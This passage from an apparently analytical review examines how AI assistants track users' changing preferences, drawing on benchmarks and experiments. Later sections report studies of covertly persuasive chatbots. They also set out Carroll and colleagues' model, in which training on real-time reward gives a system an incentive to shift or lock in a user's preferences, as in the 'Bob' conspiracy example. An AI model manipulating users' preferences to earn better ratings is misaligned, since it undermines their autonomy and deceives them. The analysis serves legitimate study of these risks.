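With *d* = 0.05 and γ = 0.9, the added loss can reach 1.0, so a system certified to within 0.5 is now certified only to within 1.5. If rewards run from 0 to 1, the highest possible total is 10, and the added loss is at most 10% of it. That share is at most 2*d* whatever the discount factor.

A simple case reaches this limit. Each week the assistant can book one of two kinds of journey, and the user values both at 0.5. It always books the first kind, which costs her nothing. Then her value for the first kind falls to 0.45 and her value for the second rises to 0.55. She now loses 0.10 in the first week, 0.09 in the second after discounting, 0.081 in the third, and so on, for a total of 1.0. (Brown and colleagues attach rewards to states. The reward of the starting state is then the same whatever the system does, and the limit is 0.9.)

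This is a worst case because it requires everything the assistant does to lose the full *d* in value, and the best alternative to gain the full *d*, at every step forever. If all her rewards rise by the same amount, she loses nothing extra. If the change affects only a rare kind of trip, she loses little. The bound also assumes the assistant never learns of the change.

But *d* may be much larger than 0.05. In the HorizonBench survey, the ratings that counted as changed moved by an average of 3.64 points, about 60% of the length of the scale. Survey ratings are not rewards, but if all her rewards could move that far, the bound would be 12 on a scale that ends at 10, so the old check would guarantee nothing. A tester could allow for drift by setting a stricter ε at onboarding, but would need some idea of how large *d* will be.

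### What an old sample still predicts

Writing with known dates gives some indirect evidence of how quickly information about a person loses its value. In *WASP*, Xie, Liao and colleagues (2026) present a method for keeping a language model's user profile up to date. To see whether updating was worthwhile, they gave a model one sample of text, drawn from Amazon reviews or abstracts of academic papers, and measured how well the model predicted a particular person's later writing. The scores below are cross-entropies, which are lower when the model predicts the actual text better.

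| Sample given to the model | Amazon reviews | Paper abstracts |
|---|---|---|
| The person's most recent writing | 2.451 | 1.993 |
| A random earlier sample | 2.474 | 2.041 |
| The person's oldest writing | 2.497 | 2.054 |
| No sample | 2.523 | 2.046 |
| Another person's writing | 2.539 | 2.058 |

For reviews, the oldest sample helps a little over a third as much as the newest. For abstracts, using the oldest sample is slightly worse than using none. All these differences are small, and they reflect subject matter as well as preferences. A chemist who moves into a new field will write different abstracts even if her tastes stay the same. But the samples are people's actual writing, some of it more than ten years apart, which the surveys of preferences do not offer.

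Xie and colleagues also ran a controlled test with simulated users who liked or disliked each of four film genres. A second batch of ratings then reversed some of these preferences. On the reversed genres, a version of their system with a fixed profile predicted the user's new opinion only 1% of the time, compared with 51% for a model with no profile. A stale profile can therefore be much worse than none, because it consistently gives the wrong answer. On genres that the second batch did not mention, the fixed profile was right 99% of the time. A version that updated its profile was right almost 100% of the time on both groups of genres.

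The simulated users' film ratings clearly showed that their preferences had reversed, but the traveller may only mention that she has a new job, and her assistant would have to infer how her preferences have changed.

### Changes that the user never states

Li and colleagues designed HorizonBench to test whether models can keep track of a user's changing preferences. Their program gives a simulated user a set of preferences and generates six months of conversations between that user and an assistant, averaging about 4,300 turns. Occasionally, a life event changes several related preferences. The user mentions the event to the assistant but does not state the new preferences in that conversation.

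In one example, a restaurant owner going through a break-up likes to be comforted with stories and images. Later events, including a fire at the restaurant and a national award, change her preference to step-by-step plans. The night before a radio debate, she asks the assistant to boost her confidence. The model under test must choose among five replies, all suitable for the occasion. One tells a story, as she would have liked in September, and another gives three steps for the next day. When a preference has changed, one of the five replies fits the old preference, so the test can show whether a wrong answer is outdated.

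Li and colleagues kept only questions that five language models all answered wrongly without seeing the history. This removed questions that a model could answer from the wording alone and reduced 45,006 candidates to 4,245. About 59% of the remaining questions involve a changed preference. The filter makes the benchmark harder than everyday use and explains how a model can score below the 20% expected from guessing, as ten of the 25 models did. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 52.8%.

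Most of the difficulty does not come from change, though. The 25 models scored an average of 25.1% on changed preferences and 27.9% on unchanged ones. Every model did worse on the changed ones, so the gap is hard to dismiss, but it is small compared with the overall failure rate.

HorizonBench is good evidence that models often fail to serve a user's current preferences, but its evidence that they favour outdated ones is weaker than the headline result suggests. The outdated option accounted for 29.2% of wrong answers, compared with the 25% expected if errors were spread evenly. Three models generated the conversations and questions, and nearly all of the excess comes from those generated by OpenAI's o3, where the figure was 38.2%. It was 25.7% and 24.6% for the other two generators.

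A model could also fail because the intended answer doesn't follow from the event. To test this, Li and colleagues took 60 questions, showed three people the old preference and the user's remarks about the event, and asked what the user would now prefer. The majority chose the intended answer on 87% of the questions. Some intended answers are therefore doubtful, but far too few to explain such low scores.

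Li and colleagues tested two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, on 200 questions about changed preferences and varied how much of the history each model saw.

| What the model saw | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| The full six months | 28.5% | 63.5% |
| Only the relevant conversations | 27.0% | 58.0% |
| The relevant conversations and one sentence stating the change | 49.0% | 69.0% |
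| The model's own notes on the relevant conversations | 21.5% | 42.0% |

Cutting the history down to the relevant conversations did not help, so the length of the history was not the main obstacle. Adding one sentence in which the user states her new preference, so that the models did not have to infer it, raised scores by 22 points for GPT-6 Astra and 11 for Gemini 4 Argon. Even with that sentence, GPT-6 Astra got about half the questions wrong.

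Gemini 4 Argon's 63.5% suggests newer models may be improving, although the 200 questions are not the full benchmark. Li and colleagues report no scores for GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 Carbon, Gemini 4 Neon or any Claude model newer than Opus 4.5, such as Claude Fable 5.2.

### Why search and memory tools miss the change

Assistants with long histories often use a search tool to find the relevant parts, but on HorizonBench this lowered scores. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 52.1% on changed preferences with the full history and 42.2% when a standard keyword search picked out ten turns. Searches based on similarity of meaning did slightly worse than the keyword search.

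The search goes wrong because the important conversation doesn't look relevant. If the traveller asks for a train on Friday, a search of her history will find her saying she would happily take a slower train to save £10, but it is less likely to find her remark that she now gets home at nine every night. In HorizonBench, the keyword search found the conversation about the life event for 18.5% of questions, while picking turns at random would have found it for 22.1%.

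Search can be useful when preferences stay the same. In *Towards Natural Personalization*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested models on fixed preferences that simulated users had revealed over several conversations. In the longest histories, search improved the models' answers more than reminders or worked examples did. A designer who tested a memory tool only on fixed preferences could easily conclude that it would keep a profile up to date.

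Memory tools that write summaries as conversations arrive did no better on HorizonBench. GPT-4.1 scored 19.9% with one of these tools, Mem0, and 19.3% with the full history. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon did worse with their own notes than with the conversations, even though they were instructed to record any preference that had changed and why.

*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) looks more closely at where such memory tools fail. Its benchmark has 400 scenarios in which a later remark makes an earlier belief about the user out of date without contradicting it. For example, a user who cycles to work every day later says they have broken a leg. When asked directly about the old belief, a memory tool named LightMem retrieved the new information for 77.5% of questions. Even when it had retrieved that information, it answered 56.1% of the questions wrongly.

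The problem began when LightMem stored the new information. It found the matching old entry among its top results in 60.5% of cases, but marked only 3.3% of these old entries as needing an update. Both the old and new entries then stayed in memory, and for direct questions the old one came first in the search results 88.2% of the time.

Chao and colleagues built a prototype, CUPMEM, that deals with the conflict when new information arrives. It decides whether to keep each affected entry, replace it, mark it as stale, or record that the current state is unknown. GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, was 8.7% accurate without a memory tool and 68.0% accurate with CUPMEM. Most of the improvement was on questions about whether an old belief still held and on requests that wrongly assumed it did. Ordinary requests make up most of what an assistant receives, but on those that mentioned neither the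 old nor the new information, accuracy with CUPMEM was only 32% to 43%.

### Recognising a change without acting on it

*STALE* tests each scenario in three ways. One is a direct question, such as whether the user still cycles to work. Another is a request based on an outdated assumption, such as one for a bike maintenance plan because the user rides every day. The third is an ordinary request, such as one for a plan for this week's commute. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 55.2% overall, but its results differed greatly between these tests.

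| Gemini 3.1 Pro on STALE | Remark about the same matter (such as a move to another city) | Remark about something else with consequences (such as the broken leg) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 92% | 69% |
| Request with an outdated assumption | 30% | 14% |
| Ordinary request | 71% | 55% |

These scenarios mostly concern circumstances, which are not quite the same as preferences. Someone with a broken leg may still love cycling. But the same pattern would matter for a preference check. If an examiner asked the traveller's assistant whether she still prefers the cheap train, it might correctly say no and yet go on booking it. *Know It, Act on It* (2026) reports a similar gap for preferences. The 16 systems it tested often recalled a preference accurately but then did poorly when they had to act on it.

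The low scores on outdated assumptions are especially concerning because people speak from habit. The traveller may ask for "the usual train" months after it stopped suiting her. *The Memory Trust Gap* (2026) describes a similar case, in which an agent books an outdated "usual airline" stored in its memory even though it also has the correct information.

Strong models do much better when the user states a change clearly and the history is simple. Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Changes*, gave models texts in which a value changed many times and asked for the latest one. With 256 old values in the text, GPT-4o returned an old one on 32 of 36 prompts, while GPT-5 and Gemini answered all 36 correctly. Much newer models still failed on complicated records. Given warehouse and software logs with 2,048 operations, GPT-5.6 Sol correctly answered 9 of 40 questions about the current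 state, and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18. Both answered all 40 correctly when given the current state directly. Few users' preferences are as complicated as a warehouse log, so a strong model should usually know about a change if the user states it clearly.

An assistant with an accurate, current profile of a user's preferences can still serve that user poorly. *VitaBench 2.0* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on sequences of tasks, such as ordering deliveries and booking travel, for 56 invented users whose preferences appeared, disappeared and changed between tasks. Even when given the user's true preferences for each task, the DeepSeek models scored only 52.7 out of 100 and the Claude models 51.2.

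Chen and colleagues also compared ways of storing the history. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 50.3% of tasks with the full history, 45.4% with its own notes, and 43.0% with only the parts a search tool selected. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older model, did worst with the full history, completing 14.0% of tasks, compared with 23.1% with notes and 20.5% with search. Shortening the history probably helps a weak model because it has trouble using a long one, but removes details that a strong model could have used. A memory design that helps one model may therefore lower the performance of its replacement.

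Performance generally fell as the sequences went on, with or without memory tools. The histories also grew longer, so the results do not show how much of the fall came from changed preferences.

Some tasks left out information the agent needed, so it had to notice what was missing and then ask the user or look it up. The Claude models averaged 27.4 on these tasks, compared with 46.0 on the other personalised tasks, and the DeepSeek and GLM models showed similar drops. An assistant that often goes ahead when it lacks information is unlikely to ask the traveller, unprompted, whether the cheap train still suits her.

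## Evidence that AI systems change what their users prefer

The train traveller's preferences drifted because of her new job, but an assistant can also induce a shift. The best evidence for this comes from experiments in which researchers randomly assign who uses an AI system, or what they use it for, and then compare the groups. Most of these experiments involve chatbots and recommendations, not assistants that make purchases, so applying their results to the traveller takes some guesswork.

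A system can change people's answers without changing their preferences. Suppose the traveller starts choosing slow trains after a conversation with her assistant. She may have learned that slow trains on her route are rarely late, which changes her beliefs but not what she wants from a journey. Or the assistant may have talked about her credit card bill, making her care more about money for the next ten minutes. Her preference has changed only if she would still choose the slow train on an ordinary day, knowing no more than she did before the conversation. A preference check straight after the conversation would record the same answer in all three cases.

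### Five minutes with a chatbot or a stranger

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments on whom people want to talk to about their feelings. Participants recalled a significant emotional experience from the past month and said whether they would rather discuss it with a chatbot or another participant. The researchers then randomly assigned each participant a partner, regardless of their choice, and told them which kind it was. Each pair exchanged text messages for five minutes. Human and AI partners had the same instructions to be supportive and empathetic. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o in the first experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the second.

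Afterwards, participants chose between an AI and a human stranger for their next emotional experience. Among those who had just talked to an AI, 70.1% chose AI, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. Those who had talked to an AI were more likely to choose AI whether they had originally asked for a human or an AI.

After the conversation, the share of people choosing AI was 25 points higher in the AI group than in the human group. Most of this gap seems to have opened because people who talked to a stranger became more willing to do so again. Before the conversation, 358 of the 529 people in the AI group (68%) and 258 of the 415 in the human group (62%) chose AI. That share then rose by about two points among people who spent five minutes with a chatbot and fell by about 17 among those who talked to a stranger. The wording of the question changed slightly between the two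 occasions, so these separate changes are less certain than the gap itself.

Participants' beliefs about their conversation partners changed too. On a seven-point scale, people who talked to the AI rated its emotional support 1.07 points higher than they had expected. People who talked to a stranger rated the stranger 1.23 points less judgmental than they had expected. Both groups had apparently underestimated their partners, and correcting this could explain their later choices without any change in what they wanted from a conversation.

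Assignment was not fully random, because the software moved participants to the AI group if it could not find them a human partner within three minutes. Shi and colleagues also excluded 23% of the people assigned to human conversations, compared with 11% of those assigned to AI, because of dropped connections, technical trouble or very short exchanges. They report that including everyone who had the conversation made little difference. More seriously, participants chose again straight after the chat, so the experiments can't show whether the effect lasted even a day.

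### A month of daily conversations

To study a longer period, Shi and colleagues ran a 28-day trial with OpenAI. Participants talked to ChatGPT (GPT-4o) for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics, or whatever they liked. At the start and end, participants said whether they would choose to talk about personal issues with a chatbot, a human or both. The results cover 981 people.

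| Assigned conversations | Chose AI, start → end | Change (points) | Chose a human, start → end | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | +11.6 | 82.6% → 72.3% | −10.3 |
| Open-ended | 24.9% → 34.4% | +9.5 | 80.5% → 75.1% | −5.4 |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | −1.2 | 83.1% → 81.6% | −1.5 |

Influences such as the news, friends' opinions and ordinary drift can change people's views of chatbots over a month, but with random assignment they should affect every group about equally. The non-personal group used the same system over the same four weeks and hardly changed. This is good evidence that the content of the conversations caused the extra rise of 12.8 points in the personal group and 10.7 in the open-ended group.

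The trial had no group that did not use ChatGPT, so it did not measure natural evolution, meaning how preferences would have developed without the system. If daily use of any kind made people keener on AI, comparing the groups would not reveal it. A large effect of this kind is unlikely, though, because the non-personal group showed no sign of it.

The open-ended result is probably the most relevant to everyday assistants, because nobody told those participants to discuss anything personal. Only about 10% of their conversations consisted of emotional support, compared with 43% in the personal group, but their preference for AI still rose by about four-fifths as much as the personal group's.

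However, the groups already differed before the trial, when 31.6% of the personal group chose AI, compared with 20.2% of the non-personal group. If the groups were about equal in size, chance would very rarely produce a gap that wide. Dropout is a likely explanation, since the 981 people were what remained of 2,539 who enrolled. People who disliked confiding in a chatbot may have been more likely to quit if they had to do it every day, which would have left a personal group that was keener on AI from the start and perhaps readier to warm to it further. After Shi and colleagues adjusted for each person's initial preference, the personal group's odds of choosing AI at the end were still three times those of the non-personal group. The adjustment cannot correct for differences in how readily people warm to a chatbot, so the 11.6 points may be too high, although the direction of the effect is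 credible.

They also looked for features of the conversations that predicted the change. People whose chatbot validated their feelings more often were more likely to choose AI at the end. But they did not assign validation at random, and people who are warming to a chatbot may tell it more about their feelings and so receive more validation.

### Learning about a new option

These people's preferences may have changed, or they may have discovered that chatbots were better listeners than they had thought. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) describes preferences as layered, from immediate wants and practical goals to longer-lasting commitments and values. Someone who wants to feel heard without being judged may find that a chatbot provides this, and choose it next time for the same reason she used to choose a friend.

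The five-minute experiments fit this explanation well. In the month-long trial, the share of participants choosing a human fell, which is harder to explain by learning alone. Participants could select both options, so those who learned that a chatbot was good could still choose a human too. Some may have decided that the chatbot was simply better, which would also be learning. Shi and colleagues report changes in beliefs only for the short experiments, so the trial does not show whether learning explains the whole fall. A stronger test would let everyone get to know both kinds of partner first, then measure whether further use still changed their choices.

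Whether a user profile stays accurate depends on what it stores. A record that a user wants to feel heard without being judged may still be right after a month, but a record that she wants to discuss personal matters only with people could be wrong, whether because she learned something or because her preference changed. In the personal group, the net rise of 11.6 percentage points means that at least 11.6% of people gave a different answer about AI at the end, and more did if some moved the other way. Some of those changes would have been response noise.

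The trial has two further limits. It recorded whom participants said they would choose, but not whom they actually turned to. It also had no follow-up survey to check whether the preference for AI faded after the daily conversations stopped.

### Priorities that shifted for a few minutes

Conversation can also change people's answers for a very short time. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, asked 200 US adults to write advice on three real dilemmas. In one, someone is offered a better-paid job in another city, but their partner likes the city where they live now. After each dilemma, participants read 19 short descriptions of people and rated how much they resembled each one, a standard way to measure values. The researchers registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out a favourable result afterwards.

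Participants had no help from AI with the first and third dilemmas. For the second, 150 talked to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The chatbots had instructions to help participants think without recommending a decision, and the instructions did not name any values. The other 50 participants read a fixed AI-written text about the considerations in the dilemma.

Right after the conversation, participants gave more weight to personal aims, such as success and independence, relative to social ones, such as security and concern for others. Compared with people who had only read a text, they shifted by 0.31 to 0.43 points, depending on the chatbot, on a measure based on six-point ratings. This is 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations, a moderate effect for conversations that were not meant to persuade anyone. By the end of the third dilemma, about six minutes later, the difference between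 the groups was indistinguishable from zero (−0.06 to +0.08 points).

At the end of the study, all the groups scored somewhat higher on personal aims than at the start, including the comparison group, who never talked to a chatbot. Without that group, researchers could have mistaken the general rise for a lasting effect of AI.

The cause of the temporary shift is less clear. People in the chatbot groups spent about four minutes longer on the second part of the session than the readers did, and they had to write their own messages, so the extra thinking may have mattered as much as anything the chatbot wrote. Participants were also advising strangers, and people may respond differently when the dilemma is their own.

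### Eight weeks of covert argument

Chatbots that try to persuade people have had large effects in experiments. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two survey experiments with 19,145 people, in which leading models moved political views more than standard campaign advertisements do. But people in experiments like these have usually agreed to discuss a topic that the researchers chose, and they may never bring it up outside an experiment.

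Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a situation closer to everyday use. They built their own chatbot service and gave people four weeks to get used to it. They then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to use either a covertly persuasive version or an ordinary one for eight weeks. The covert version argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone without conditions. It did this at most once per conversation, in one or two sentences, and only when there was a natural opening. At the end, some people in the ordinary group had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

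The covert version moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no version of one question, about payments of $1,500 a month, the covert version produced a shift of 1 percentage point and the open conversation a shift of 21. The 1-point shift is not distinguishable from zero (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7).

One reason for the weak covert effect is that the chatbot had few openings to bring up basic income. It did so in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never saw it mentioned, even after the researchers added features that encouraged talk about the economy. Rarity is only part of the explanation, because Velez and colleagues estimated an effect of just 0.068 standard deviations even among people who did receive the argument. People whose usual topics offered more openings had more than twice as many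 persuasive conversations as those with few openings, but were no more persuaded. A passing remark is also much weaker than a sustained discussion, and the sentences about basic income came to a median of 54 words per conversation in the covert version, compared with 212 in the open one.

The timing of the surveys also favoured the open conversation, because people answered immediately after it, whereas many in the covert group had last seen the argument days or weeks earlier. Among those who had an opening for the topic within 24 hours of the final survey, the covert effect was 0.099 standard deviations, about three times the overall figure. This difference would be expected if the effect of each remark fades quickly, but Velez and colleagues caution against interpreting it causally, because people's own behaviour determined who had a recent opening.

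Political views also combine beliefs and preferences. Someone may turn against basic income because she now thinks it would raise prices, without caring any less about poverty. The study measured support for the policy, so it cannot show whether people's beliefs or their preferences changed.

The train traveller's assistant would have many more chances to influence her taste in trains than a general chatbot has to discuss basic income, since every booking is about trains. But brief remarks had little effect in the study even when they reached people, and some users noticed them. The covert group was slightly more likely to think that the chatbot was trying to persuade them and slightly less willing to keep using it. An assistant that encouraged what its user already liked might arouse less suspicion. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner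 and Jakesch, 2026), 1,000 people discussed a topic with chatbots that had random opinions. They rated the chatbots that shared their views as more trustworthy and more persuasive, though these ratings don't show that anyone changed their mind.

### Recommendations and displayed ratings

Experiments on recommender systems, which suggest products or films, began long before current chatbots. *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2013) reports a series of laboratory experiments on how people respond when a system shows them the rating it predicts they will give. In one experiment, participants watched a television episode, and some saw an invented prediction of 1.5 or 4.5 stars. People's ratings moved towards the prediction they saw, roughly in proportion to how far the researchers had shifted it. The movement also depended on how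 reliable people thought the system was.

This is called anchoring, and it can make a profile look more accurate than it is. Suppose the traveller would rate a night train 3 out of 5, but her assistant predicts 4.5 and shows her the prediction before she answers. If the prediction pulls her answer 30% of the way towards it (an invented figure), she answers 3.45. The assistant's apparent error falls from 1.5 to 1.05, although it has learned nothing about her. If it then stores 3.45 as her preference, the distortion also enters the profile. *De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems* describes how distorted ratings contaminate the information a recommender uses for later suggestions.

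In the laboratory experiments, people rated the programme right after viewing it, so the results do not show whether they continued to like it more. They may have enjoyed it more or only given it a different rating.

Recommendations also inform people. *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* (2022), a field experiment on films, found that much of the influence recommendations have on people's choices comes from the information they provide. A viewer who watches an obscure film after a recommendation may already have liked that kind of film but not known this one existed.

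Changing people's deeper views through recommendations seems harder. Princeton's School of Public and International Affairs reports that researchers gave just under 9,000 people access to a YouTube-like service with videos on gun control and the minimum wage, and varied how politically slanted its recommendations were. More slanted recommendations had no detectable polarising effect in the short term. The researchers could not rule out effects from long exposure or on small groups of vulnerable people.

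### What a check would pick up

When a preference check takes place during a conversation or within minutes of it, the tester should worry most about anchoring and momentary priorities. These are especially troublesome in an onboarding conversation, because the assistant may build its profile and be tested in the same sitting. Suppose the traveller normally gives time a weight of 0.4, but half an hour of talk about her career raises it above 0.5 for a few minutes. The assistant learns the higher weight and passes the test because her answers still reflect it. The next morning she would again choose the cheap train, which the assistant has learned to refuse. Rahman and colleagues suggest measuring values before the interaction, independently of the system, or again after a delay.

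People construct some preferences as they answer, so even a neutral questionnaire can influence those preferences. In research that Kanwal and Tran review, people's stated preferences varied with whether they chose between options, rated them or put a price on them. A tester can at least hide the assistant's prediction until the user has answered.

Waiting a day would probably remove most of the shift in priorities that Rahman and colleagues found, but it would do less to undo deliberate persuasion. In a pilot by Velez and colleagues, participants discussed social media with a chatbot instructed to present either a positive or a balanced view. The positive version moved attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations, and about 60% of that shift (0.101) remained three weeks later. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports that conversations with AI reduced people's confidence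 in their political beliefs for up to 21 days. No one knows how much of the 21-point shift on basic income lasted, because the researchers cancelled a planned follow-up survey after finding such a small covert effect.

The change in Shi and colleagues' trial may be the most difficult for re-verification, which means repeating the check during use. The change was moderate in size, concerned a practical choice that an assistant might well store, and built up over a month of ordinary conversation. A tester cannot wait for the system's influence to wear off while someone is still using it every day. New answers would show that the user now prefers to confide in a chatbot, but not whether she would have developed that preference without using one.

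## Why a system can gain from changing its user

Training can produce a system that changes its user's preferences even if nobody designed it to. Developers often train systems to get good responses from people, such as clicks, high ratings or repeat visits. A system can get better responses by serving the preferences its user already has, or by moving her towards preferences that are easier to serve. If changing her preferences gets better responses in total, training will tend to favour it. Carroll and colleagues built a formal model to work out when this happens.

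### A model in which the user can change

The model is the Dynamic Reward MDP, or DR-MDP. Like an ordinary MDP, it has a set of states *S* and a set of actions *A*. It adds a set Θ of conditions the user might be in. Each condition θ has its own reward function R_θ(*s*, *a*, *s*′), which gives the value, to a user in that condition, of the system taking action *a* in state *s* and the world moving to state *s*′. A transition function T(*s*′, θ′ | *s*, θ, *a*) gives the probability of each combination of next state and next condition, so one action can change the world, the user or both. If the assistant books the train traveller a fast train, she has less money, which changes the state. She may also get used to the speed, which would change her condition.

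Carroll and colleagues call θ the user's cognitive state. It covers anything that affects her ratings, including beliefs and moods, so θ can change while her preferences stay the same. They define it this broadly because current methods of learning a reward function from people's responses cannot separate such factors from preferences.

Carroll and colleagues judge whether a system influenced someone by comparing it with a system that does nothing at every step. The path θ would follow under the inactive system (or the probability of each possible path, if chance plays a part) is the user's natural evolution. A policy influences the user if it changes that path or those probabilities. The traveller's new job would have raised her weight on time anyway, so that rise is part of her natural evolution. An assistant that made the weight rise further would be influencing her, and so would one that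 held it at 0.4.

A scoring rule creates an incentive for influence if every policy with the highest possible score influences the user. This definition does not involve intention. For example, if a developer rewards a system only for acting at random, and random actions happen to change people, the rule creates an incentive for influence even though the score does not depend on the user.

The comparison with doing nothing is clear in theory but less clear in practice, because a news feed has to show something. In one example, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as doing nothing, and they admit that this choice is somewhat arbitrary.

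### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the simplest example, a system can show a user, Bob, conspiracy theories or do nothing. If it shows them, Bob becomes a conspiracy theorist or remains one. If it does nothing, he keeps or returns to his natural preferences at the next step. His rating of each action depends on whether he is a conspiracy theorist when the system takes it.

| Bob's preferences at the time | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
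|---|---|---|
| Natural | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced | −100 | 100 |

With his natural preferences, Bob would want the system never to show him this material, even if he somehow became a conspiracy theorist. Once influenced, he would want the system always to show it to him.

Suppose training scores each step by the preferences Bob has at that step, which Carroll and colleagues call real-time reward. A recommender that learns by trial and error from clicks has roughly this score, because each click comes from the user as she is at that moment. Over a horizon of *H* steps, the total is

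R_θ₀(*s*₀, *a*₀, *s*₁) + R_θ₁(*s*₁, *a*₁, *s*₂) + … , with one term for each of the *H* steps.

A system that always does nothing earns 10*H*. A system that always shows Bob conspiracy theories loses 100 on the first step, when he still has his natural preferences, and earns 100 on every later step.

| Horizon | Always do nothing | Always influence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 10 | −100 |
| 2 steps | 20 | 0 |
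| 3 steps | 30 | 100 |
| 10 steps | 100 | 800 |

Influencing the user gives a higher total score from the third step onward, and the advantage grows by 90 with each further step. If the score is instead summed over infinitely many steps with a discount factor γ, influencing the user scores higher whenever γ is above 0.55, which is low for a system meant to plan ahead.

This system would fail a preference check on the first day, when Bob rates its conduct at −100, but would pass one a step later if Bob were asked again.

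One objection is that the result depends on the numbers. If Bob really dreads becoming a conspiracy theorist, he should count the first step as a loss of far more than 100 points, and more still when he has longer to live with the change. Carroll and colleagues reply that the influenced Bob could then raise his own numbers in the same way, and the natural Bob could raise his again, without end. The total also treats 100 points from one version of Bob as equal to 100 points from the other, and it is unclear how anyone could test whether they are.

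Another of their examples shows why this last assumption matters. A user at first rates doing nothing at 5 and an influencing action at 0. Once influenced, the user rates doing nothing at 25 and influencing at 20. The user prefers the system to do nothing both before and after, by the same margin of 5. Yet over three steps, doing nothing scores 15, while influencing twice and then stopping scores 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. The score is higher only because the influenced user rates both actions higher.

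Training can find such a policy without a special component for persuasion. Once a designer chooses to optimize real-time reward, adding θ to the state turns the DR-MDP into an ordinary MDP, and standard training methods apply.

### Scoring by the preferences recorded at the start

A designer might try to remove the incentive by scoring every step with the user's initial preferences, R_θ₀. Changing the user's preferences would then not change how the system is scored. A tester who keeps judging the assistant by the user's onboarding answers is using the same standard.

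This works well if Bob starts with his natural preferences, since the best policy is then to leave him alone. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the system records his preferences, the best policy is to show him conspiracy theories at every step. If some chance event returned him to his natural preferences, the system would do best to influence him again, even though he would then rate being influenced at −100. This is lock-in, which means keeping a user's preferences as they were at one moment when they would otherwise have changed.

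Carroll and colleagues also describe a therapy chatbot that learns a client's preferences while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. If the chatbot were trained to satisfy those preferences over many conversations, it would probably encourage those patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

A system can also lock in a user's preferences by keeping experiences from them. Carroll and colleagues imagine a robot and a person cooking together in a video game, where each soup needs three onions and one plate. At first the person enjoys only serving the soup, but doing a job makes them enjoy it more. Adding a single onion would shift half the weight in their preferences to onions. They would then serve less, so a robot scored by their starting preferences does best by stopping them from ever adding an onion, even when the onion would have raised their score in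 the game. A robot scored by the person's current preferences can instead gain by blocking the plates until the person gives up and fetches onions, because a partner who loves onions gets more enjoyment from each soup.

The traveller's assistant could do something similar. If it maximises her spring preferences while she still approves each booking, it has a reason never to offer her a trip that might give her a taste for speed, because she would then start to turn down the cheap trains.

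Scoring by the starting preferences does not even ensure that the user keeps them. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, whether or not it would make him happy. He does nothing about it, though his assistant could motivate him. If he did become a poet, he would dislike the life. By his starting preferences, being a poet is the best outcome, so the best policy pushes him into it and keeps him there. He then no longer wants to be a poet, and he rates his life −10 at every step for as long as the assistant keeps encouraging him.

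| Example, over three steps or more | Best policy by current preferences | Best policy by starting preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Bob, natural at the start | Turn him into a conspiracy theorist | Leave him alone |
| Bob, already a conspiracy theorist | Keep him one | Keep him one, and turn him back if he changes |
| Derek | Leave him alone | Push him into poetry and keep him there |

Relearning the user's preferences from time to time would help Derek but not Bob. Carroll and colleagues work out the best policies for a system that makes a new plan at every step and scores it by the user's latest preferences. This system still pushes Derek into poetry, but it stops once he is unhappy. When it asks Bob the conspiracy theorist again, he says he wants more of the same, so it gives him more. Checking again can therefore catch a change that the user has come to regret, but not one that she now endorses.

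Carroll and colleagues compare six other scoring rules and find that each either allows undesirable influence or leaves the system able to do very little.

### How far ahead the system plans

With a horizon of one or two steps, the best policy for the natural Bob is to leave him alone, even when judged by real-time reward. Some researchers have recommended short horizons as a way to prevent influence, but Carroll and colleagues find that the horizon affects influence in three ways, one of which counts against this advice.

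A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible. If changing someone's taste takes 20 conversations, a system scored over only 10 conversations in training cannot learn that the change is worth making.

It also gives influence more time to repay its cost, as it did with Bob. Theorem 1 in the paper makes this precise for a simple class of DR-MDPs. They have finitely many states and actions, nothing in them happens by chance, and there are only two reward functions. The user starts in state *s*₀ with natural preferences, θ_N. A particular action, in a state that the system can reach, gives her influenced preferences, θ_I, and she can never change back. Call the state just after that action *s*′. Write r̄(π, *s*, θ) for the average real-time reward per step that policy π earns in the long run, starting from state *s* with the user in condition θ. Suppose some policy π satisfies

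r̄(π, *s*′, θ_I) − max r̄(π₀, *s*₀, θ_N) > ε

for some ε above zero, where the maximum covers every policy π₀ that never influences the user. Then real-time reward creates an incentive for influence at every sufficiently long horizon. In words, if a changed user is worth more per step in the long run than an unchanged one, a system that plans far enough ahead does best to change her.

The proof relies on the loss from changing the user occurring only once. Its average per step shrinks towards zero as the number of steps, *h*, grows, while the total advantage of having a changed user grows in proportion to *h*. Suppose the traveller rates every trip, and her assistant can average at most 6 points with her current taste. If she came to insist on fast trains, it could average 7. Even if her ratings fell by 40 points in total while her taste was changing, the assistant would be ahead after another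 41 trips.

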